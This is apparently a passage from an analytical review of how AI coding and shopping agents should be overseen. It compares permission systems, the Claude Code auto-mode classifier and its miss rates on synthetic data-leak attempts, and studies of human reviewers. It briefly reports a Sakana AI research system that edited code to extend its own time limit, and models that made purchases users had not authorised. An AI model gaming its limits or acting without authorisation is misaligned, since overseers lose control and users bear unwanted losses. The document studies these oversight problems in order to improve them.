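- Hard constraints come before the learned score, so no number of approvals can wear them away. An employer could have a specialist write them, but by default they cover only the dangers the developer has thought of.
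- Some actions keep a minimum level of checking even for a trusted developer. Reading a file for the first time and changing a public interface are two examples. A security-sensitive path also prevents Hedwig from skipping approval of the plan. These floors explain the permissive developer's four check-ins, but the person who answers them is the same one who approves everything.
- A developer can revoke trust for one area, such as interface changes, without erasing the rest of the history. To do so, they first have to notice that something has gone wrong.

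Hedwig also runs the project's tests and counts past failures against similar actions, but a silent defect, by definition, passes every test. If the developer misses it too, Hedwig records a successful change and becomes more likely to make the next one without asking. The developer's corrections might show some skill, but Hedwig uses them to guide the agent rather than to grade the developer, and it has no way to check whether a correction was right. To measure the developer's skill, it would need independent evidence of which mistakes they catch, such as how they respond to errors planted on purpose.

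### What a user likes and what an agent may do

A user's choices can rest on preference, trust or competence, and these justify different things. For example, a shopkeeper might have an agent maintain the shop's website. The shopkeeper prefers large photographs and few interruptions, and nobody else needs to approve either. After 30 correct price updates, they trust the agent with prices, which is reasonable if the agent is in fact reliable at updating them. A competent shopkeeper would also notice if a new payment form sent customers' card numbers to the wrong place. If the shopkeeper can't spot that, their approval of the form doesn't protect anyone, however much they want the form or trust the agent.

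Even when the only question is what a person wants, liking a result is different from letting an agent commit to it. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied this difference in online shopping. They drew on real reviews to build 270 cases of clothing purchases and hotel bookings. Each set of cases began with one where every condition was favourable: the item suited the shopper, the product information answered their main concern, the price was normal, they could return it, and there was no rush. They then made one or two of these conditions worse while keeping the product the same. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

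Even in the entirely favourable cases, people withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those 37 they asked the agent to confirm first. The researchers gave the same cases to sixteen AI models and told them that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want needless interruptions. When a person had not authorised an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. Giving each model a short list of rules derived from that person's answers cut the rate of these purchases by 35 percentage points on average, though the researchers tested the rules on the same cases they were derived from.

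Shimizu and colleagues found that people drew the line in different places and that software could partly learn where, which supports letting individuals set the level. After 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, a simple model predicted whether they would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%. In a related comparison, always guessing the person's more common answer was right 68% of the time. The participants were role-playing and risked no money of their own. The researchers also did not ask them the same questions twice, so some of the apparent differences between people may be inconsistency.

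The software's learning did not carry over from one kind of purchase to another. One person labelled all 270 cases. A model fitted to their answers in one field, clothing or hotels, predicted 83% to 91% of their other answers in that field but only 31% to 32% in the other, no better than guessing among three options. If that is typical, a user who lets an agent book hotels freely has shown little about how it should buy shoes, and Hedwig's separate weights for each repository are a sensible precaution.

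Shoppers also have the authority to decide what an agent may do with their own money. If a shopper says the agent may buy non-returnable shoes, then it may, and at worst the shopper is left with a pair that doesn't fit. But a developer's or shopkeeper's approval of a payment form doesn't determine whether it leaks card numbers. It therefore makes sense to let users tighten an agent's limits whenever they like, and loosen them where the losses would be their own. Where customers or colleagues would bear the losses, someone who can judge the risk should set how far users may loosen the limits.

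## The case for rules based on the agent and the action

Whoever sets an agent's limits can base them on how much damage an action could do and how reliably the agent has done that kind of work. The same rules can then apply to every user, without anyone having to assess users' skill first. For example, an agent could edit a draft without asking but need approval to delete a shared database, whether it works for an intern or the head of engineering.

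Basing rules on the agent and the action has broad support among people who work on AI safety. Singapore convened a scientific meeting on the subject in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting consensus, which holds that wider autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". It recommends that developers relax approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable. It also recommends that organisations deploying the agent match human intervention to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity, but it does not include the competence of the person intervening among these criteria.

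### Why agents and actions are easier to grade

How much damage an action could do depends largely on facts that a specialist can check once, in advance, and write into a rule, such as whether a backup exists or who else uses a server. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk in fields such as healthcare. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that already works roughly this way. Its agents can freely read files and edit the user's own workflow directories, but they need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. The system's developers would want evidence that the agent can perform a class of action reliably without human correction before letting it run unattended.

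Agents are also easier to test than people. If a company runs an agent on a kind of task 300 times and sees no harmful mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the rate of harmful mistakes is below 1%. Estimating an overseer's detection rate to within 20 percentage points takes about 24 mistakes, so if the agent errs 5% of the time, the overseer has to review about 480 outputs. Planting errors would speed this up, but the company would still have to test each overseer separately, whereas one test of the agent covers everyone who uses it.

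An agent's record can go out of date, though. *Soei* (2026) proposes tracking the evidence behind coding agents' work. It would grant autonomy by class of task and withdraw it automatically if repeated tests or live use showed a decline, for example after a model upgrade. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a record from the agent's own session may support a judgement about reliability, but that a security claim also needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit.

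Reversibility can be hard to judge too. A team can easily restore a deleted branch if a colleague has a copy, but may lose the work for good if nobody does.

### Claude Code's automated check

Auto mode puts much of this into practice. When Anthropic launched it in March 2026, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic was worried about approval fatigue. Many users had stopped seeing most prompts. Anthropic found in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude showed them.

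In auto mode, the agent can read files and make most edits inside the project without a check, because version control lets the user review the edits later. The checking model, called a classifier, judges most other actions before they run. It decides whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The classifier would block the branch deletion described earlier, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

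The classifier makes a quick first pass that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders more carefully whatever it flagged. The table gives Anthropic's launch figures.

| Test | Measure | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
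| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass prevents many interruptions for users but causes more misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred too much from something the user had said. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

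In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment built for the study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

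The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

This is the best evidence for the position, though it comes from the company that sells the product. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and the average doesn't show how the most skilled testers did. Data from real use also support the position. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users don't choose their mode at random, and a model graded the harm.

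Anthropic has since made the classifier stricter. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the change. The classifier should also now never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans. Its documentation still warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

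The classifier's protection does not depend on the user's skill. Suppose that in the earlier example it costs nothing and catches 83% of harmful mistakes. Anyone could then profitably delegate the $40 task as long as the potential loss was below about $4,700, compared with a limit of $1,400 when the advanced overseer reviews the work. But the classifier looks for actions that are destructive or go beyond the request, and it doesn't check whether ordinary code edits are correct. If half of the agent's harmful mistakes were silent defects in those edits, the limit would fall to about $1,370, slightly below the advanced overseer's.

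### The Digital Apprentice

Rules can also depend on the agent's record. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a design in which an agent earns wider permission one skill at a time. An agent at a coaching practice might book sessions by itself while a coach still approved its advice to clients. Each skill has four tiers:

- Observe only: the agent studies how a professional works and produces no output.
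- Sandbox: it writes drafts, and a person reviews all of them before they take effect.
- Draft: it prepares work for real use, and a person approves the work before it affects anyone outside.
- Autonomous: it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

To leave the first tier, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be below a set ceiling and lower than it was three batches of work earlier. If there is a validated quality score, enough of the outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the system records who did. This is a stronger safeguard than in Hedwig, where a run of approvals can reduce checking without anyone making a separate decision.

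The system automatically demotes the agent if its correction rate rises above a limit or if it starts getting requests too unlike those it has handled before. To get the permission back, the agent has to meet the criteria again and receive a new authorisation. It makes sense to require authorisation only for promotion, because promoting an agent by mistake can do real damage, while demoting one by mistake mostly wastes time.

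The requirement to improve is odd. Taken literally, it rules out promoting an agent whose work never needed correcting, because that agent's correction rate cannot fall.

The evidence for the design is also thin. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per comparison and had an AI model score the output. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned a professional's material into structured guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then recovered after the system changed its method. The pilot measured the quality of drafts, so it can't show whether agents that met the promotion criteria would work well alone.

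### Hard cases still reach a person

These designs all leave some decisions to people. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, and the Digital Apprentice needs someone to authorise promotions and handle exceptions. If the rules settle the easy cases, people are left with the hard ones, where their skill should matter most.

In the tester study, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If each decision had gone back to the tester and they had answered the same way, about 85% of those commands would have run. But people would probably take more care over a rare prompt that came with a warning, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that they can refuse.

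However, most of those warnings could be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the launch figures imply that out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 safe ones. Five blocks in six would be mistakes, so a user who couldn't tell which blocks were correct might reasonably get into the habit of overruling the classifier.

A defender of these rules can reply that a company can send the hard cases to a few specialists, so only their skill matters. Someone working alone has no specialists to turn to, so the rule has to either forbid the action or rely on that person's judgement.

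### An agent's record also reflects its reviewers

Suppose an agent gets two-thirds of its tasks right and a reviewer catches and fixes 70% of its mistakes. About 90% of the finished work is then correct. *Minimal Oversight* uses this example to distinguish an agent's raw competence, its quality before correction, from the quality of the finished work. It calls the problem "masking" because good reviewers can hide an agent's weakness. A company that looked only at the finished work might decide the agent no longer needed a reviewer, and the share of bad work would then rise from about 10% to 33%. In the paper's simulations, which used synthetic data, policies that relied on corrected quality gave agents 36% too much authority, though real workplaces could differ a lot.

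Counting corrections, as the Digital Apprentice does, creates the opposite bias, making an agent look better when its reviewer is worse. The table applies both measures to the agent from the worked example, which errs 5% of the time, assuming that reviewers fix every mistake they catch and never change work that was already right.

| Reviewer | Outputs corrected | Finished work that is right |
|---|---|---|
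| Nobody | 0% | 95.0% |
| Beginner | 0.8% | 95.8% |
| Advanced overseer | 2.9% | 97.9% |
| Perfect reviewer | 5.0% | 100% |

If the ceiling for promotion were 2%, this agent could meet it under the beginner but not under the advanced overseer. An agent that got 11% of its work wrong could also meet it under the beginner. Weber and Taneja recognise that few corrections may mean the reviewer is complacent, and they recommend periodic checks with seeded errors (known mistakes inserted to see whether the reviewer catches them). But these checks test the reviewer, and rules based on the agent were supposed to make that unnecessary.

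*Minimal Oversight* recommends recording results before and after correction and basing the agent's authority on the earlier results. It is hard to find out which uncorrected outputs were right. If the usual reviewer decides, every mistake they miss counts in the agent's favour. An expert could mark a random sample instead, or the company could use tests that don't depend on the reviewer.

### How far agents get without outside checks

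Tests of this kind show that a good record on single tasks can be a poor guide to longer unattended work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, which they gave to ten coding agents. Each request began a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it, and hidden tests checked the result. The agent received no feedback and got the next request even if its work was broken.

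On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of chains. Much of the drop from 95% to 51% would occur even if mistakes never affected later work, because an agent with a 95% chance of success on each request would get all 20 in a chain right only 36% of the time. The agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% is higher because it also counts chains in which the agent had fixed its mistakes by the end.

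Comparing the same request on different starting code gives better evidence that undetected errors do further harm. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from their own undetected mistake than when they started from the original developers' code. When their own earlier work had passed the hidden tests, they did only about one point worse than on the developers' code. The extra failures therefore came mainly from the undetected mistakes, not from agents writing code that is hard to build on.

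Agents rarely fixed these mistakes unprompted. Depending on the model, they repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request. When told once, without details, that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. Telling them this after each failed request and allowing one repair attempt raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. However, the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 points.

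This is fairly strong evidence against leaving a coding agent alone through a long series of dependent tasks. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where people often try a feature before asking for the next one. Many of the projects were small, AI models wrote the specifications, and passing a test does not guarantee that a user would be happy.

#### What tests and automated reviewers can supply

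The outside check does not have to come from a person, and a person who provides it does not always have to be an expert. Someone who can't read code may still notice that a button has stopped working, which is enough to send the message. They can also raise some false alarms without doing much harm. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct piece of work in ten, the share of completed chains fell by at most two percentage points. Silent defects are harder to catch because nothing visible goes wrong.

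Tests can catch some of those mistakes, provided they don't come from the agent alone. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Independent tests can also give an agent more information than a bare rejection. For the two models that Cuadron and Gupta examined on this point, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of bare rejection. For nearly every model, the most common fault was breaking something the agent had not been asked to change. A team that adds independent tests after each request and reruns the old ones should catch many of these faults.

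Automated reviewers did much worse at this job. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and on average the models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These results are consistent with auto mode's, because a command that deletes a shared database looks dangerous, whereas a reviewer may have to work out what a program does in an unusual case to see that it is wrong. For now, it makes more sense to rely on automated reviewers to stop dangerous actions than to certify that code is correct.

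Good tests still take skill to write, but they can protect many people who lack that skill. A database specialist might write a test that fails whenever a change loses customer records, and it would protect a web designer who could not have spotted the fault. Such tests are harder to write for a contract or a marketing plan, where people may disagree about what counts as correct.

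## The case against relying on individual overseers

Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to catch and fix three in seven silent defects. Critics of individual oversight accept that some people supervise better than others, but they doubt that anyone does it well enough, for long enough, to keep an agent safe. If they are right, a company that ranks its staff by oversight skill will trust its best overseers too much and later blame them unfairly when an agent fails.

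### Why capable people miss mistakes

Agents produce a lot of material quickly, and most of it is right. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and a specialist needs 30 seconds to understand each one. Reviewing that hour's work takes 100 minutes, so the specialist must fall behind or skip some of it. The specialist also has more to read than the actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other components, some of which can change or disappear before anyone reads them.

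*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. If an agent errs 1% of the time, its overseer sees about 99 sound pieces of work for every bad one, and the bad one may look sound too. They give the example of an automated research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results could easily have missed this.

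A person's vigilance can also change within a session, as it did when Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of commands over time. If the advanced programmers' detection rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 57% to about 17%, the beginners' rate. This is only an illustration, since refusing a command is a different task from finding a defect. But it suggests that a skill test taken when someone is fresh could poorly predict how they will do after an hour of approvals.

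Skill is also only part of what an overseer needs. According to Passi and Singh, an overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and have the chance to step in before a failure does harm. A company can hire for the knowledge, but the other three depend mostly on how the vendor built the agent and how the company organised the work. Even an expert cannot use their expertise if the agent shows them only a progress bar.

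Passi and Singh worry that users will become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". An official ranking of overseers' skill could make the problem worse. If a company has certified an engineer to supervise database changes and the agent deletes a table, the company can cite the certificate to blame the engineer, even if it gave the engineer 40 other changes to review that afternoon.

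### How oversight could weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents need supervision while they run. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, and people who review only the output miss some errors.
2. This job falls mainly to the user, who is also trying to get their own work done. At each request, they have to judge the action as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and what it has already done.
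3. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
4. The longer they work this way, the less able they are to do better. They get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, and they lose track of what the system is doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it needs help.
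5. Weak oversight may then affect the agent. Tired people approve confident plans that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, the agent will produce more such plans, which people will scrutinise even less.

The fourth step matters most for fitting autonomy to the person. If it is right, someone who earns a high autonomy level by catching an agent's mistakes could gradually lose that ability while working at that level. But much of the evidence for it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who review its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi treat the two groups together because an agent's user is usually also its overseer. A dedicated reviewer who still writes code every day might keep their skills.

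The fifth step is more speculative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call it a potential feedback loop and don't measure it in a deployed agent. But something similar can happen without retraining, as when Hedwig reduces its checks after a run of approvals.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They also dispute the objection that better-aligned agents will need less careful supervision, because nobody has yet shown this and training on people's preferences could make matters worse if those people have stopped looking closely.

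### Redesigning the overseer's job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers and employers to redesign the job of overseeing agents around the limits of human attention, and do not conclude that people should stop doing it. They collect remedies from research on psychology, automation and interface design.

Deliberate pauses make the overseer think before approving. The overseer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't sway them, or answer a question such as "What are you assuming if you approve this?" The agent could also offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

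Better displays are meant to restore situation awareness, the overseer's grasp of what the agent is doing and what it means. For instance, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the overseer can see how they fit. Automated checks could handle anything that doesn't need judgement.

Employers can rotate people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without the agent. They can also enforce breaks and divide long or high-stakes jobs into shifts. Fatigue training teaches overseers to notice when their attention is slipping, but its weakness is that it relies on tired people to notice that they are tired. Breaks and rotation don't rely on this, so they are probably more dependable.

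People who regularly practice without the agent keep the knowledge they need to judge its work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares this practice to pilots regularly flying without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require it rather than rely on each person's good intentions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest tracking how long people spend on reviews and planting errors in the agent's work. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measures without supervising any better. Another proposal is that nobody should approve an output they benefit from. That would rule out the usual arrangement with coding agents, in which the developer who wants the feature also approves the commands.

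These remedies are plausible, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi have not tested them together on agents, and a few are their own new proposals. Vendors may also be reluctant to adopt them, because early evidence suggests that users dislike designs that stop them relying on AI too much.

### Microsoft's tests of better displays

Microsoft Research has tested one of these remedies, better displays. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its work as a long list of steps, summaries and screenshots.

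In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on several tasks at once. Among the completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

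The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to that process. The checklist took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. However, each display was used with different tasks, which may explain part of these differences.

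For the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record of the agent's work and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| Measure | Standard display | New display |
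|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Both came from fewer false alarms. But the detection rate stayed at 54%, and people who accepted a wrong answer became more sure of it.

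With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. On the other hand, the researchers prepared the checklists by hand, and an automated version might be worse. The checklists also relied on the agent's own account of its work, so they could show a green tick beside a requirement the agent had wrongly reported as met.

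In the earlier worked example, a display like this would make little difference. If it cut the cost of a review by 5%, from $10 to $9.50, an overseer who caught 54% of errors could profitably delegate tasks with a potential loss of up to about $1,330 instead of $1,310. If it also made the overseer overconfident, they might delegate tasks well above that limit. The study therefore gives little support to the hope that design can replace skill, but it doesn't rule it out. Another display might do better, and the study had no group of novices to show whether the new display helps them more than experts.

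### Institutional approval and a general cap

Green (2021) is more sceptical about how much training and better design can help. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can say that a person is checking the results. Blame then falls on frontline staff instead of the agency that chose the system or the vendor that built it. Green has also pointed out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

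Green wants to shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could proceed. The second stage suits a welfare office better than a software company, which has no electorate. But a company could adopt the first stage by refusing to rely on its reviewers until they have caught enough deliberately planted errors in a trial.

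A general cap on autonomy goes further, because it applies however good the overseer is. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems on five levels by how much the AI model controls. The levels range from systems where the model's output has no effect on what the program does next to systems where the model writes and runs new code. At the lower four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the top level, the agent may create security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

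Mitchell and colleagues consider how autonomy affects values such as privacy, security, safety and efficiency. They find that several risks grow as people give up control, and that some benefits grow too, but no clear benefit requires full autonomy. They therefore oppose developing fully autonomous agents but accept semi-autonomous ones, which keep some human control. To show why that control matters, they cite a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it is also an argument for organised cross-checks, since nobody had to rely on one gifted operator.

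It is unclear where this cap would fall. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. Claude Code and Codex do this routinely, so a cap based on the scale would forbid them even for a user who approves every command. A cap based on the definition could allow them inside a secure sandbox, which seems more workable.

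The three conclusions would lead to different decisions about an agent that maintains a company's refund script:

- Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would redesign the review. The reviewer might see which customers' refunds would change, have to pause before approving, and hand over to a colleague after a set time.
- Green's approach would have the company first show that the agent belongs in this job and that its reviewers catch errors.
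- A general cap would forbid an agent that could write and run code outside fixed limits, even if the company's best programmer were watching.

Some of these works share authors, so their agreement should count for somewhat less than agreement between separate groups. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh worked on both the case for a cap and the case for redesign, and Samir Passi worked on both the case for redesign and *The Oversight Fallacy*.

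### Someone still has to do the job

Even a company with well-designed reviews has to choose who does them. If the company in the earlier example rotated reviews of the refund script equally between the developer and the bookkeeper, the average detection rate would fall from 57% to 37%, unless the breaks from reviewing considerably improved the developer's detection rate. Rotation works better when all the reviewers can do the job, so the company still has to know which people can.

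The critics largely agree that an overseer's skill matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want employers to give oversight roles to people with the expertise to evaluate the output. Passi and Singh say that employers should assign oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and domain expertise to make it meaningful. The World Economic Forum wants rules to require a "demonstrated ability to override the system", which sounds much like a test of individual skill.

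Supports may also help some people more than others. Suppose a deliberate pause raises the cost of a review from $10 to $15. The advanced overseer's detection rate would have to rise from 57% to 64% to keep the $1,400 limit on profitable delegation. The beginner's would have to more than double, from 17% to over 37.5%, before their review could make any unprofitable delegation profitable. A pause gives people time to use what they know, but an extra minute won't help someone understand a refund script they can't read. A display that points to the suspicious line might help the beginner more. People also prefer different displays. When participants in Microsoft's second study ranked the three new displays and the original, at least one person ranked each display first and at least one ranked it last.

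The case against relying on individual overseers therefore implies that individual limits are insufficient, but it doesn't rule them out. A general cap would override personal levels only above a certain point, and Green's approach would delay relying on personal levels until there was evidence for them. Both leave room for differences between people. Ruling out individual limits would require showing that volume and fatigue cancel the advantage of skill, and none of these works shows that.

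The critics' evidence does affect how to set sensible limits for individual overseers. For example, a developer's permission to approve refund changes could lapse after an hour of reviewing and return after a break. If the developer missed an error planted as a test, the company could move the work to a colleague until the developer had retrained.

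## Do skilled overseers catch more of an agent's mistakes?

Only a few studies have counted how many mistakes people of different skill levels catch, and their results conflict. Other studies measure something related, such as whether the work got done or whether anyone ran the tests.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

The most direct evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues that supplied the detection rates in the worked example. They gave 36 people, who all knew at least basic Python, six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed them but had a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks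 covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the agent had to total what each member owed, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect caught and fixed it. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times, but it also merged back-to-back classes. Only one person in 12 fixed that defect.

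The table groups the results by participants' self-rated Python skill. The counts are approximate, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated as if every task were independent.

| Self-rated level | People | Silent defects caught and fixed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% (2 of 12) | 5% to 45% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% (18 of 46) | 26% to 54% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% (8 of 14) | 33% to 79% |

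The trend is statistically significant but modest (a rank correlation of 0.34, p = 0.041). It rests on six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and one more catch would have raised the beginners' detection rate from 17% to 25%. A practice exercise confirmed that everyone knew basic Python, but participants rated themselves on the three skill levels, so modesty or overconfidence could have put some in the wrong group. The beginners could also have received harder defects by chance. The data therefore can't show whether beginners fall below the one-in-four detection rate that mattered in the delegation example.

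People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were no better at catching defects than people who rarely did.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where people went wrong. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They missed what the evidence meant in five of these cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in the other 26. They fixed two more defects by other means.

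So the most common failure was not knowing what to look for. One would expect knowledge of the subject to help with this, although Dissanayake and colleagues don't break these stages down by proficiency.

#### Alertness as well as skill

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

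A visible failure seemed to help participants fix silent defects, but only briefly. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, people did about equally well before and after a visible failure, at 39% and 40%.

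After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. That gain is about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediates. Some of it may come from participants working out what the experiment was testing, since one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Still, it suggests that the same person can supervise quite differently from one hour to the next, depending on whether they expect to find defects.

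### An experiment in which expertise made no difference

Kaufman and Murali (2026) report a contrary result in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions, each with an assertion written by an AI model. Each assertion was a line of code that stated what must be true of the function's result and raised an error if it wasn't. The programmers had to say whether each assertion was correct.

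They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, about the same as tossing a coin. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion for it looked plausible but would reject a correct result if the first list contained a duplicate. Only 10% of the people who saw that assertion noticed the error.

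Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of AI models predicted accuracy. This is the strongest evidence against a skill effect in programming, and the study had a larger group than Dissanayake and colleagues' did.

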